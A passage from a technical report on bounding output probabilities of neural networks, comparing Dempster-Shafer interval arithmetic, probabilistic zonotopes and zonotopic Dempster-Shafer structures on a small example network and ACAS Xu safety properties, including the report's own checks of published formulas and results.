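### Adding without knowing the dependence

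If the dependence between X and Y is unknown, the product of two weights may not equal the joint probability of their intervals, so the method bounds the CDF of the sum Z = X + Y directly. It uses the Fréchet inequalities, which bound the probability of a combined event given only the probabilities of its parts.

Split a threshold z into any two numbers x and y with x + y = z. If X ≤ x and Y ≤ y both hold, then Z ≤ z. Two events with probabilities p and q happen together with probability at least p + q − 1, since otherwise they would need more than the total probability of 1. In the other direction, Z ≤ z is impossible unless X ≤ x or Y ≤ y, and the probability that at least one of two events happens is at most p + q. Every split gives a valid pair of bounds, so the method keeps the best ones:

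- lower curve: L_Z(z) = the largest value of max(0, L_X(x) + L_Y(y) − 1) over all splits x + y = z
- upper curve: U_Z(z) = the smallest value of min(1, U_X(x) + U_Y(y)) over all splits x + y = z

The curves of a DSI are staircases, so the results are too, and slicing them again produces a new list of intervals. Goubault and Putot mention algorithms based on these inequalities and others based on linear programming, and note that most give the same result.

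Not knowing the dependence between inputs can widen the probability bounds considerably, even for one addition. If both inputs are uniform and independent, x1 + x2 ≥ 2 has probability 1/16. If their dependence is unknown, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1/4. It is 0 if x2 always equals −x1/2, since the sum is then x1/2, which is at most 1. It is 1/4 if x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≥ 0.5 always occur together, each in a quarter of cases, with smaller values of x1 paired with larger values of x2.

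An engineer's knowledge of dependence often falls between the two extremes of independence and complete ignorance. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling Dempster-Shafer theory and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues review ways to include such partial information in a calculation. The plain DSI analysis of a network uses only the two extremes.

### Keeping the list short

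Pairwise addition makes the list grow quickly. A first-layer unit in an ACAS Xu network adds five inputs, and with 100 focal elements per input, keeping every combination would give that unit 10 billion focal elements. Goubault and Putot therefore merge focal elements after each operation. They replace a group of intervals with the smallest interval that contains them all and give it their total weight. The merged list is still sound, because any value in one of the small intervals also lies in the large one.

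For x1 − x2, merging [−2, 1] with [−3, 0] gives [−3, 1], and merging [0, 3] with [−1, 2] gives [−1, 3]. Each of these two focal elements has weight 0.5. The true probability that x1 − x2 ≤ 0 is 0.5. The four original intervals give a lower bound of 0.25, because [−3, 0] has weight 0.25 and contains no positive values. Both merged intervals contain positive values, so merging reduces the lower bound to 0.

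The choice of groups also matters, and it is better to merge intervals that lie close together. Merging [−3, 0] with [0, 3], and [−2, 1] with [−1, 2], would have given [−3, 3] and [−2, 2]. Both reach below −1.5, so the upper probability of x1 − x2 ≤ −1.5 would be 1, compared with 0.5 under the first grouping.

Merging follows every addition, so a sum with many terms requires many merges. Goubault and Putot add the terms from left to right and describe this order as arbitrary. Another order could give somewhat different bounds, but any order gives valid bounds.

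### The ReLU step and the dependence graph

ReLU replaces the ends of each focal element with max(0, lower end) and max(0, upper end) and leaves the weights unchanged. As x runs over an interval, max(0, x) takes exactly the values between the new ends, so this step adds no approximation error for the unit itself. Intervals entirely below 0 collapse to the point 0, and their combined weight forms an atom there, which a DSI can represent.

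Before each addition, the method uses a dependence graph to choose between the rule for independent variables and the one for unknown dependence. The graph's nodes are variables, and its edges join variables that are not independent. The user supplies the edges between inputs. When the method computes a new variable from old ones, it joins the new variable to every old one that has a nonzero coefficient in the sum.

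In the example network with independent inputs, x1 and x2 have no edge between them, so the analysis can multiply the weights of their intervals in the first layer. Both hidden units are then linked to x1 and x2, and therefore to each other, so the analysis has to use the rule for unknown dependence in the second layer. In a fully connected network, nearly every pair of hidden units shares an input, and Goubault and Putot note in their lecture slides that the analysis applies this rule systematically from the second layer on.

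Multiplying weights in the second layer as well would give tighter but incorrect bounds, because the hidden units are not independent. The output y2 = h1 + h2 equals 0 only when both hidden units are off, which happens when x1 is below −|x2|. For independent uniform inputs, this has probability 0.375. Each hidden unit is off half the time, so a verifier that treated them as independent would put the probability near 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With enough focal elements, its interval would narrow around 0.25 and exclude the true value.

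For the left-to-right sum to be sound, each new term must be independent of all the earlier ones taken together, so an absent edge has to mean more than pairwise independence. For example, let X1 and X2 be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let X3 = X1·X2. Any two of the three are independent, so a graph that records only pairs has no edges. But their sum is 3 with probability 1/4, and multiplying all the weights would give 1/8. Inputs that are independent in the usual sense meet the stronger condition.

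### The example through both layers

With two focal elements per input and independent uniform inputs, the whole calculation fits on a page. Goubault and Putot go through it in their paper. The first affine step and the merge have already turned x1 − x2 into [−3, 1] and [−1, 3], with weight 0.5 each. ReLU changes these into [0, 1] and [0, 3]. The sum x1 + x2 leads to the same pair, so h1 and h2 have identical lists:

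h1 and h2: [0, 1] with weight 0.5, [0, 3] with weight 0.5

The first output is y1 = h1 − h2. Since h1 is never negative, y1 can be as low as −2 only if h2 is at least 2. The interval [0, 1] for h2 rules this out and [0, 3] does not, so the probability that y1 ≤ −2 is at most 0.5. In the formula for the upper curve, this argument corresponds to a split with x just below 0. No focal element ends there, and a program that tried only splits at the ends of intervals would miss it and return 1. Repeating the argument for other thresholds gives the full list:

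y1: [−3, 1] with weight 0.5, [−1, 3] with weight 0.5

For y2 = h1 + h2, the lower ends are both 0, because nothing prevents the two units from being off. The upper ends follow from the lower curve. It is certain that h1 ≤ 3, and h2 ≤ 1 has probability at least 0.5, so y2 ≤ 4 has probability at least 0.5. That y2 ≤ 6 is certain. Hence:

y2: [0, 4] with weight 0.5, [0, 6] with weight 0.5

Belief and plausibility give the lower and upper bounds on each probability. Neither interval for y1 lies entirely below −2, but one reaches it, so P(y1 ≤ −2) is in [0, 0.5]. Neither interval for y2 lies entirely above 2, but both reach it, so P(y2 ≥ 2) is in [0, 1]. An unsafe output needs both conditions, so its probability is at most 0.5. Plain interval analysis shows only that the ranges [−3, 3] and [0, 6] contain unsafe values. The exact probabilities are 0 for y1 ≤ −2 and 0.25 for y2 ≥ 2, so the bounds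 could be much tighter.

### Why more intervals stop helping

The obvious remedy is to divide the inputs more finely. Goubault and Putot's conference slides list results for independent uniform inputs with 2 to 1,000 focal elements per input. The last two rows of the table below are calculated by hand.

| Focal elements per input | P(y1 ≤ −2) | P(y2 ≥ 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.7 |
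| 100 | 0 to 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0 to 0.063 | 0.062 to 0.502 |
| Limit of the method | 0 to 0.0625 | 0.0625 to 0.5 |
| Exact value | 0 | 0.25 |

Increasing the number of focal elements from 10 to 100 tightens the bounds considerably. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 barely changes them and makes the running time about a hundred times longer, in line with the growth in the number of pairs.

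We can find the limit by assuming that the verifier has the exact CDFs of h1 and h2. For independent uniform inputs, each hidden unit is at least 2 with probability 1/16 and at least 1 with probability 1/4. The event y1 ≤ −2 requires h2 ≥ 2, so its probability is at most 1/16. The event y2 ≥ 2 requires at least one hidden unit to be 1 or more, so its probability is at most 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Its probability is also at least 1/16, because y2 ≥ 2 whenever h2 ≥ 2.

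These bounds cannot be improved from the two CDFs alone, because for each bound, some pairing of the values of h1 with those of h2 attains it. For instance, the CDFs allow h1 to be 0 every time h2 is 2 or more, but the network does not. When both units are on, h2 − h1 = 2·x2, and since x2 is at most 1, h2 exceeds h1 by at most 2. Using this linear relation would lower the upper bound on P(y1 ≤ −2) from 1/16 to 0, but separate lists of intervals for h1 and h2 cannot represent it.

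Geometrically, this loss is called the wrapping effect. As (x1, x2) ranges over the input box, (x1 − x2, x1 + x2) ranges over a tilted rectangle with area 16. The smallest upright box around that rectangle is [−3, 3] × [−3, 3], with area 36, so the network cannot reach more than half of the box. For example, reaching the corner (3, 3) would require x1 = 3. Goubault and Putot stress that even the best possible affine step for boxes is inexact for this reason. The wrapping effect also explains why refinement never changes the outermost ranges of the outputs. They stay at [−3, 3] for y1 and [0, 6] for y2, exactly as in interval analysis, although the true ranges are [−2, 2] and [0, 4].

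Wrapping within a single pair of focal elements becomes negligible as N grows, because the pair shrinks. The relation between h1 and h2 is still missing, however, and because their dependence is treated as unknown, the bounds must allow for the worst pairing. The same calculation shows this effect for normal inputs as well as uniform ones. With means of 0 and standard deviations of 2/3 and 1/3, x1 + x2 ≥ 2 has probability 0.0037 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1 has probability 0.090. The predicted limits are then 0.0037 for P(y1 ≤ −2) and 0.18 for the upper bound on P(y2 ≥ 2). With 1,000 focal elements, Goubault and Putot report 0.004 and 0.182, while the exact probability that y2 ≥ 2 is about 0.067.

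If the dependence between the inputs is also unknown, the first layer loses precision in the same way as the second. With 100 focal elements and uniform inputs, Goubault and Putot obtain [0, 0.26] for P(y1 ≤ −2) and [0, 1] for P(y2 ≥ 2). The second interval is the widest possible, and no refinement would narrow it. The probability that x1 + x2 ≥ 1 is 1/2 under some dependence, and the probability that x1 − x2 ≥ 1 is 1/2 under another. The second layer adds these two worst cases to get 1, although no single dependence between x1 and x2 could produce both along with the pairing of h1 and h2 that the bound requires. All of this width is approximation error, since the exact values are the same under every dependence.

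Allowing for unknown dependence loosens the bounds less when the inputs are normally distributed. Goubault and Putot's slides give upper bounds of 0.05 and 0.59 on the two probabilities when the dependence is unknown, compared with 0.01 and 0.2 when the inputs are independent.

The example has only one hidden layer. In a deeper network, each layer takes the previous layer's widened lists as input and widens them again. *Approximate Interval Method for Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation using Polynomial Chaos* describes the same problem in systems that evolve over time, where interval bounds are conservative when a variable occurs more than once, weight spreads to values that the evidence never supported, and the problem gets worse the longer the propagation runs. To fix this, a verifier can replace the intervals with shapes such as zonotopes, which can represent linear relations, or track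 the dependence explicitly with a copula.

### Several conditions at once

For a safety property Hy ≤ w, the DSI method computes a separate list for each row of Hy and uses it to find an interval for the probability of that row's inequality. It then combines these intervals into one for the whole property. In the published paper, Goubault and Putot take the smallest lower bound as the combined lower bound and the smallest upper bound as the combined upper bound. They justify this on the grounds that a conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts.

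That argument proves the upper bound but not the lower one. Heads and tails on one toss of a fair coin each have probability 0.5, so the smallest individual lower bound is 0.5, but the probability that both happen is 0. This counterexample and the network below are this report's checks of the printed formula, not results from the paper.

The same failure occurs in a small network. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], with outputs y1 = max(0, x) and y2 = max(0, −x), and require that both outputs be at least 0.05. At least one output is always 0, so the requirement is never met. Divide the range of x into 20 focal elements of width 0.1, each with weight 0.05. After the ReLU step, nine of the focal elements for y1 lie entirely above 0.05 and one more lies partly above it, so the probability that y1 ≥ 0.05 is between 0.45 and 0.5. The same holds for y2. Both intervals are correct, but the printed rule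 combines them into [0.45, 0.5] for the probability that both outputs are at least 0.05, which is actually 0.

A safe lower bound comes from counting failures. If the m-th of M conditions holds with probability at least p_m, it fails with probability at most 1 − p_m. The probability that at least one condition fails is at most the sum of these values, so all M conditions hold together with probability at least

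max(0, p_1 + p_2 + … + p_M − (M − 1))

For the small network, this lower bound is max(0, 0.45 + 0.45 − 1) = 0. No larger value is safe if we know only the individual lower bounds, because the failures of the different conditions might never overlap, in which case their probabilities add up.

The two formulas agree if any individual lower bound is 0, since both then give 0, or if all the lower bounds are 1. The first case applies to the published results for the example network, where the lower bound on P(y1 ≤ −2) is always 0. The results on the ACAS Xu networks come from the later zonotope method, which tests all the inequalities together on each focal element and so doesn't need to combine separate intervals. In the slides for their September 2024 conference talk, Goubault and Putot mention a corrected table of results for the example network, but no change to the rule for conjunctions.

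The error is more serious when the inequalities describe the required behaviour, because the lower bound is then the safety claim itself. When they describe unsafe outputs, an inflated lower bound exaggerates the danger, but the upper bound, which a safety case relies on, remains valid. For example, an ACAS Xu network advises "clear of conflict" when four inequalities hold. If each holds with probability at least 0.9, the printed rule would give a lower bound of 0.9 for the advisory, but the valid bound is only 0.6. To guarantee that the probability of not getting the advisory is below 0.00001, the upper bounds on the four inequalities' failure probabilities must add up to less than 0.00001.

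## Replacing intervals with zonotopes

Both hidden units of the example network depend on the same two inputs, so their values are related. Separate lists of intervals cannot represent this relationship, but zonotopes can. In a zonotope, every quantity is a linear expression in a shared set of variables called noise symbols (ε1, ε2 and so on), each between −1 and 1. Two quantities that contain the same noise symbol change together when it changes.

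### Affine layers

A zonotope in n dimensions has a centre c and p generators g1, …, gp, all of them vectors with n entries. It is the set of points

c + ε1·g1 + ε2·g2 + … + εp·gp, where every εj lies in [−1, 1]

If the generators are the columns of a matrix Γ, each point in the zonotope has the form c + Γε. The highest value of coordinate i is c_i plus the sum of the absolute values in row i of Γ, and the lowest is c_i minus that sum. A box is the special case in which each generator is parallel to a different axis.

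Goubault and colleagues draw the zonotope with x = 20 + 4ε1 + 2ε3 + 3ε4 and y = 10 − 2ε1 + ε2 − ε4. x ranges from 11 to 29 and y from 6 to 14. At x = 29, ε1, ε3 and ε4 must all equal 1, so y = 7 + ε2 and lies between 6 and 8, whereas the box around the zonotope would allow y to be as high as 14.

An affine layer multiplies by a matrix A and adds a vector b. Applied to a point of the zonotope, it gives

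A(c + Γε) + b = (Ac + b) + (AΓ)ε

An affine layer maps a zonotope to another zonotope with the same noise symbols, a new centre Ac + b and new generators AΓ. The new zonotope contains exactly the points that the layer can produce from the original one, so this step adds no approximation error.

In the running example, x1 = 2ε1 and x2 = ε2. The first layer computes x1 − x2 = 2ε1 − ε2 and x1 + x2 = 2ε1 + ε2. These expressions describe the tilted rectangle of area 16 that interval analysis had to enlarge to a square of area 36. Without the ReLU step, the second layer would subtract the second expression from the first to get −2ε2, which lies in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic would subtract [−3, 3] from [−3, 3] and get [−6, 6], because it cannot cancel the 2ε1 that both expressions contain.

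### The ReLU relaxation

Applying ReLU to a zonotope usually produces a shape that is not a zonotope. Whether a unit causes this depends on the range [l, u] of its input. If l ≥ 0, the unit passes its input on unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. In both cases the unit is stable and the zonotope stays exact. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and the verifier has to enclose its output with linear bounds.

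The usual enclosure is a parallelogram around the graph of ReLU over [l, u]. Its upper edge joins the graph's two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u), so it has slope λ = u/(u − l). Its lower edge passes through the origin with the same slope. The graph stays between the edges, which are a vertical distance −ul/(u − l) apart. Taking the line halfway between them and allowing half that distance on either side gives

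max(0, x) = λx + μ + μ·ε_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

Since l is negative, μ is positive. For every x in the range, some value of ε_new between −1 and 1 makes the equation true.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) derives the same slope by shearing a box of height u. With slope λ, the lower edge is λx and the upper edge is λx + (1 − λ)u, so a steeper slope makes the parallelogram thinner. But the upper edge must not fall below 0 at x = l, so λ can be at most u/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1, the slope is 1/2 and μ is 1/4. The output range is [−0.5, 1], which includes negative values that ReLU never produces. The box would give [0, 1] but would not record how the unit's output depends on its input.

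Each unstable unit adds one generator (*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, 2026). A network with five hidden layers of 20 units can therefore add up to 100 generators.

In the example network, both hidden units have inputs in [−3, 3], so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.75:

- h1 = 0.75 + ε1 − 0.5ε2 + 0.75ε3
- h2 = 0.75 + ε1 + 0.5ε2 + 0.75ε4
- y1 = h1 − h2 = −ε2 + 0.75ε3 − 0.75ε4
- y2 = h1 + h2 = 1.5 + 2ε1 + 0.75ε3 + 0.75ε4

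This puts y1 in [−2.5, 2.5] and y2 in [−2, 5]. Interval analysis gave [−3, 3] and [0, 6], and the true ranges are [−2, 2] and [0, 4]. The zonotope gives a tighter range for y1, but its range for y2 is wider than the one from interval analysis because both relaxations allow negative values.

### Probabilistic zonotopes

*A generalization of p-boxes to affine arithmetic* (Bouissou, Goubault and colleagues, 2011) adds probability to zonotopes by attaching a DSI to each noise symbol. It distinguishes symbols that come from the inputs, which are independent of one another, from symbols created by nonlinear operations, whose dependence is unknown.

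Their main test was a digital filter that computes each output from the last three inputs and its own last two outputs. The inputs were independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. In simulation, the output after 15 steps stayed within ±3.25. Plain DSI arithmetic could only bound it by about ±233,000, because it treated the earlier outputs as quantities with unknown dependence. Since the filter is linear, the new method could write each output as a weighted sum of independent inputs and do all the DSI arithmetic at the end. Bouissou and colleagues measured precision by multiplying each focal element's width by its weight and adding up the results. After 100 steps, this total was 0.49 for the new method and more than 10^32 for plain DSI arithmetic. The new method took about 6 seconds, and plain DSI arithmetic took 205.

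*Static Analysis of Programs with Imprecise Probabilistic Inputs*, by Adje, Bouissou and colleagues, extends the method to programs with branches and loops. Its example is also a filter, but each input is uniformly distributed on [−A, A], where A can be anywhere between 0 and 0.2 and can change from one input to the next.

For a neural network, Goubault and Putot run the ordinary zonotope analysis once, on the whole input range. They then rescale each input's DSI to [−1, 1] and attach it to that input's noise symbol. Each symbol from a ReLU unit gets a single focal element, [−1, 1] with weight 1, because the analysis keeps no information about its distribution. Adding such a symbol widens every interval by the same amount on both sides and leaves the weights unchanged, whatever its dependence on the other symbols.

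With two focal elements per input, ε1 and ε2 each lie in [−1, 0] or [0, 1] with weight 0.5. The two ReLU terms in y1 can add or subtract up to 1.5 in total. So y1 has the focal elements [−2.5, 1.5] and [−1.5, 2.5], and y2 has [−2, 3] and [0, 5], all with weight 0.5. This bounds P(y1 ≤ −2) between 0 and 0.5 and P(y2 ≥ 2) between 0 and 1, the same as with plain DSIs.

Slicing the inputs more finely tightens the bounds only to a limit. The expression for y1 can reach −2 only if −ε2 − 1.5 ≤ −2, which means ε2 ≥ 0.5. For a uniform input this has probability 0.25. Similarly, y2 can reach 2 if ε1 ≥ −0.5, which has probability 0.75, and is certain to reach 2 only if ε1 = 1, which has probability 0. The bounds therefore approach [0, 0.25] and [0, 0.75] and get no closer to the exact values of 0 and 0.25. More focal elements describe ε1 and ε2 more precisely but do not reduce the 1.5 that the ReLU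 terms contribute.

The inputs determine the ReLU terms. Solving the relaxation of h1 for its noise symbol gives ε3 = 2|x1 − x2|/3 − 1, so the inputs' distributions imply a distribution for ε3. Bouissou and colleagues computed a DSI for the new symbol that each multiplication creates. A similar calculation for ReLU might tighten the bounds, although the verifier would still have to combine ε3 with the other symbols without knowing their dependence.

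### Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer structures

The relaxation is loose because it covers the whole input range at once. Goubault and Putot's most precise method slices the inputs before analyzing the network instead of afterwards. It uses a zonotopic Dempster-Shafer structure (DSZ), a list of zonotopes with weights that add up to 1. Adje and colleagues credit Monniaux with an earlier program analysis that also used weighted sets, which could be of any kind that the analysis supported.

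For independent inputs, the method has four steps:

1. Slice each input's p-box into weighted intervals.
2. Form every combination of one interval per input. Each combination is a box, and its weight is the product of the weights of its intervals.
3. Propagate each box through the network separately as a zonotope.
4. For the lower bound, add the weights of the output zonotopes that lie entirely inside the event. For the upper bound, add the weights of those that touch it.

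The method is sound for the same reason as a DSI. A box is drawn with probability equal to its weight, the input lies somewhere in that box, and the output must then lie in the corresponding zonotope. The number of zonotopes stays the same from layer to layer, so the method doesn't need the merging that makes DSIs less precise. But it needs many zonotopes at the start, since two inputs with 1,000 intervals each give a million boxes.

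With two intervals per input, the example has four boxes of weight 0.25. Take the one with x1 in [0, 2] and x2 in [0, 1], so that x1 = 1 + ε1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5ε2. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [0, 3], so the second hidden unit is stable and h2 = 1.5 + ε1 + 0.5ε2. The difference x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 2], so the first unit is unstable, with λ = 2/3 and μ = 1/3:

- h1 = 2/3 + (2/3)ε1 − (1/3)ε2 + (1/3)ε3
- y1 = −5/6 − (1/3)ε1 − (5/6)ε2 + (1/3)ε3
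- y2 = 13/6 + (5/3)ε1 + (1/6)ε2 + (1/3)ε3

Only one ReLU term remains, and its size has fallen from 0.75 to 1/3. The same steps for all four boxes give these ranges:

| x1 | x2 | Range of y1 | Range of y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 0] | [−1, 0] | −0.67 to 1 | −0.67 to 1 |
| [−2, 0] | [0, 1] | −1 to 0.67 | −0.67 to 1 |
| [0, 2] | [−1, 0] | −0.67 to 2.33 | 0 to 4.33 |
| [0, 2] | [0, 1] | −2.33 to 0.67 | 0 to 4.33 |

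Only the last zonotope reaches y1 ≤ −2, so P(y1 ≤ −2) is in [0, 0.25]. The last two reach y2 ≥ 2, but neither lies entirely above 2, so P(y2 ≥ 2) is in [0, 0.5]. With the same two slices per input, both upper bounds are half those of the other methods.

Only the last zonotope can satisfy both conditions for an unsafe output, so the probability of an unsafe output is in [0, 0.25]. A better relaxation would not lower the upper bound, because this zonotope's box contains the input (2, 1), which produces the unsafe output (−2, 4). Only smaller boxes can lower it, by reducing the weight that counts as possibly unsafe.

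### Conjunctions

To check a property Hy ≤ w, the verifier multiplies each output zonotope by H, which is exact because the map is affine. Every point in the zonotope satisfies the property if the maximum of each row is at most the corresponding entry of w. The total weight of such zonotopes is a lower bound on the probability that all the conditions hold together, so the verifier doesn't need to combine separate probabilities using a rule that could fail.

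The printed rule for DSIs failed on the small network with outputs max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Each of the same 20 slices of x lies on one side of 0, so one of the two outputs is exactly 0 throughout the slice. As a result, no zonotope intersects the region where both outputs are at least 0.05, and DSZ correctly returns 0 for both probability bounds.

The upper bound can still be too high if the verifier checks each row separately, because different points of a zonotope may satisfy different rows. For example, the segment of points (ε1, −ε1) reaches y1 ≥ 0.5 at one end and y2 ≥ 0.5 at the other. No point satisfies both conditions, but the row-by-row test would still count the segment's weight towards the upper bound. Linear programming can decide exactly whether any choice of noise symbols meets all the conditions, but it takes more computation per zonotope.

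### When the bounds converge

If the input distributions are known exactly and have no atoms, the boxes and the relaxation error both shrink as the number of slices grows. For a unit whose input range has width u − l, the new term μ is at most (u − l)/8, which it reaches when the range is centred on 0. Halving the widths of the boxes therefore halves the largest possible μ in the first layer. Later layers can magnify this term, but by a factor that depends only on the network's weights. Most boxes also stop having unstable units. In the example, a unit is unstable only on boxes crossed by the line x1 = x2 or the line x1 = −x2, and these make up a shrinking share of the total.

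The gap between the two probability bounds is the total weight of the zonotopes that touch the event without lying entirely inside it. As the boxes shrink, these zonotopes lie closer and closer to the edge of the event. If an output has probability 0 of falling exactly on that edge, both bounds approach the true probability.

When a p-box has a gap between its curves, slicing it more finely does not shrink its focal elements to points. For example, x1 can have a uniform distribution on [a, 2], with a between −2 and −1, represented by the four overlapping slices. With two slices for x2, a hand calculation of the eight zonotopes gives bounds of [0.25, 0.5] on P(y2 ≥ 2). The slices alone already gave this interval for x1 ≥ 1, so propagation left the bounds unchanged. With more slices, the bounds approach the exact range of 0.25 to 0.333.

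Using more slices does not tighten the bounds for every event. If only the input ranges are known, every slice of x1 is the whole interval [−2, 2] and every slice of x2 is [−1, 1]. Every zonotope is then the same as the one for the full range, which extends down to y1 = −2.5. The upper probability of y1 ≤ −2.2 therefore stays at 1 however many slices the analyst uses, although the network's actual y1 never falls below −2. The analyst can avoid this by dividing each wide box into smaller ones for the propagation, without splitting its probability weight among them. The box then counts as touching the event only if at least one of its pieces does.

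Multiplying weights in the second step also requires independent inputs, and Goubault and Putot restrict DSZ to that case. The later method of Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues works when the dependence between inputs is only partly known, but it uses intervals as focal elements again.

### Comparing the methods on the example

The two tables below use the corrected results from the slides of Goubault and Putot. Both inputs are independent. The uniform rows cover the ranges of the running example, and the normal rows use normal distributions cut to the same ranges. For P(y2 ≥ 2), the exact value is 0.25 with uniform inputs:

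| Inputs | Focal elements per input | DSI | Probabilistic zonotopes | DSZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Uniform | 10 | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Uniform | 100 | 0.05 to 0.52 | 0 to 0.76 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| Uniform | 1,000 | 0.062 to 0.502 | 0 to 0.751 | 0.25 to 0.251 |
| Normal | 10 | 0 to 0.277 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Normal | 100 | 0 to 0.186 | 0 to 0.94 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
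| Normal | 1,000 | 0.003 to 0.182 | 0 to 0.934 | 0.066 to 0.067 |

The DSZ bounds are as tight as the slicing of x1 allows. With 10 uniform slices, for example, two slices lie entirely above 1 and a third contains 1, so the slicing alone gives bounds of 0.2 and 0.3. In every row, the width of the DSZ interval equals the weight of one slice.

Probabilistic zonotopes do worse than plain DSIs here, even though they keep the link between the two hidden units. A DSI applies ReLU to each focal element exactly, while the probabilistic zonotope relaxes each unit once over its full range. Probabilistic zonotopes do better than DSIs when the dependence between the inputs is unknown. Their bounds stay the same because each output's expression contains only one of ε1 and ε2 (ε2 for y1, ε1 for y2). With 100 uniform focal elements, the bounds on P(y2 ≥ 2) are then 0 to 0.76 for probabilistic zonotopes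 and 0 to 1 for DSIs.

The methods take similar amounts of time on a network this small. With 1,000 uniform elements, probabilistic zonotopes took 1.2 seconds, DSIs took 2.4 seconds and DSZ took 3 seconds.

For P(y1 ≤ −2), every lower bound is 0 except one, so the table mostly shows upper bounds:

| Inputs | Focal elements per input | DSI | Probabilistic zonotopes | DSZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
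| Uniform | 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Uniform | 100 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.0014 |
| Uniform | 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.251 | 0.000003 |
| Normal | 10 | 0.017 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Normal | 100 | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.0004 |
| Normal | 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.067 | 0.00006 to 0.00011 |

Two features of the DSZ column need an explanation, and the calculations that follow are this report's own, not Goubault and Putot's.

The published upper bounds for 100 and 1,000 uniform elements are lower than the method's rule allows. Any box that contains a point with x2 = 1 and x1 ≥ 1 can produce y1 = −2 exactly, so its zonotope touches the event. With 1,000 elements per input, 251 of the million boxes contain such a point, which gives an upper bound of about 0.00025 instead of 0.000003. With 100 elements, the count gives 0.0026 instead of 0.0014. With 2 and 10 elements, the count matches the published figures.

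The likely cause is floating-point rounding, which can turn an end point of −2 into a number slightly above −2, so the program misses the contact. The published bounds are still true for uniform inputs, because the exact probability is 0, but they are not valid for every distribution the focal elements describe. For example, x2 could put all the weight of its top slice, 0.001, on the single point 1. With x1 uniform, y1 ≤ −2 would then have probability 0.00025. An implementation can prevent this rounding error by rounding the ends of every range outwards.

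### Cutting off the tails of a normal distribution

The positive lower bound in the last row, 0.00006, fits the earlier explanation that the program clamped the tails, moving them onto the edges of the range. An ordinary truncated normal distribution, which discards the tails and rescales the rest, would make the exact probability 0.

A count of the slices supports this explanation. The standard deviations are 2/3 for x1 and 1/3 for x2. At 1,000 slices, the top slice of x2 covers probability levels from 0.999 to 1. The full normal distribution reaches level 0.999 at 1.03, which is beyond the edge, so clamping turns the whole slice into the point 1. Of the slices of x1, 66 lie entirely at or above 1. Combining them with the point slice gives 66 boxes that are certain to satisfy y1 ≤ −2, each with weight 0.000001, so the lower bound is 0.000066. At 100 slices, the top slice of x2 runs from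 about 0.78 to 1 instead of being a point, so the lower bound is 0, as in the table.

The published bounds on P(y2 ≥ 2), 0.066 and 0.067, provide a second check. This event requires x1 ≥ 1, which has probability 0.0668 under clamping and 0.0656 under rescaling, so only the clamping value lies within the bounds. The published experiments on ACAS Xu networks similarly built the focal elements from the full normal distribution and then cut each one to the input range.

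If the inputs are not cut at all, x2 can exceed 1 and the event y1 ≤ −2 gains some further inputs beyond the original range. The exact probabilities for the three treatments are:

| Treatment of the tails | P(y1 ≤ −2) | P(y2 ≥ 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded, with the rest rescaled | 0 | 0.0656 |
| Moved onto the edges | 0.00009 | 0.0668 |
| Kept | 0.00012 | 0.0669 |
| Published DSZ bounds, 1,000 elements | 0.00006 to 0.00011 | 0.066 to 0.067 |

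The published interval for y1 contains the value from clamped inputs but neither of the others. A report could reasonably describe all three inputs as "normal, cut to the range" or simply "normal", and for most events the choice would hardly matter. But here, if failures must be rarer than 0.00001, the network passes with rescaled inputs and fails by a factor of nine with clamped ones.

The right treatment depends on where the inputs come from. A sensor that saturates at the end of its range reports the end value whenever the true quantity is beyond it, so its readings have atoms there. If the system rejects readings outside the range and takes new ones, the rescaled distribution fits better. An analyst who doesn't know which applies can enclose both CDFs in one p-box for each input. With independent inputs, the probability that y1 ≤ −2 then lies between 0 and 0.00009.

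## Dependence between inputs

The zonotope method weights each box of inputs by multiplying the weights of its slices, which is correct only if the inputs are independent. Real inputs often depend on one another. In collision avoidance, for example, the distance to another aircraft may vary with its speed. A verifier can use a copula to assign the weights without assuming independence.

### Copulas

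The level of an input x1 with a continuous CDF F1 is the value F1(x1). A level of 0.9 means that 90% of the distribution lies at or below x1. Levels are uniformly distributed on [0, 1] whatever the distribution of x1, so the distribution of levels contains no information about the distribution of x1. The copula of several inputs is the joint CDF of their levels. For two inputs, the copula C(u, v) is the probability that the level of x1 is at most u and the level of x2 is at most v.

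Sklar's theorem says that every joint CDF F can be written in terms of the single CDFs and a copula:

F(x1, x2) = C(F1(x1), F2(x2))

If F1 and F2 are continuous, only one copula satisfies this equation. In the other direction, any copula combined with any two CDFs gives a valid joint distribution, which is why an engineer can supply the dependence separately from the boxes. Gray and colleagues single out three copulas:

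- Π(u, v) = uv, for independent inputs
- M(u, v) = min(u, v), for inputs that always have the same level
- W(u, v) = max(0, u + v − 1), for inputs with opposite levels, so that one is high exactly when the other is low

Every copula of two inputs lies between the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds W and M. The same inequalities bounded the sum of two variables with unknown dependence.

In the example network with uniform inputs, y2 ≥ 2 and y1 ≤ −1 both hold when x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≥ 0.5, so both levels are at least 0.75. The probability is 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + C(0.75, 0.75), which equals 0.0625 for Π, 0.25 for M and 0 for W. These are the same values found earlier by direct argument.

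### Weights from a copula

The expression just used is a copula volume, the probability that the levels fall in a given rectangle. For levels between u1 and u2 and between v1 and v2, it is

V = C(u2, v2) − C(u1, v2) − C(u2, v1) + C(u1, v1)

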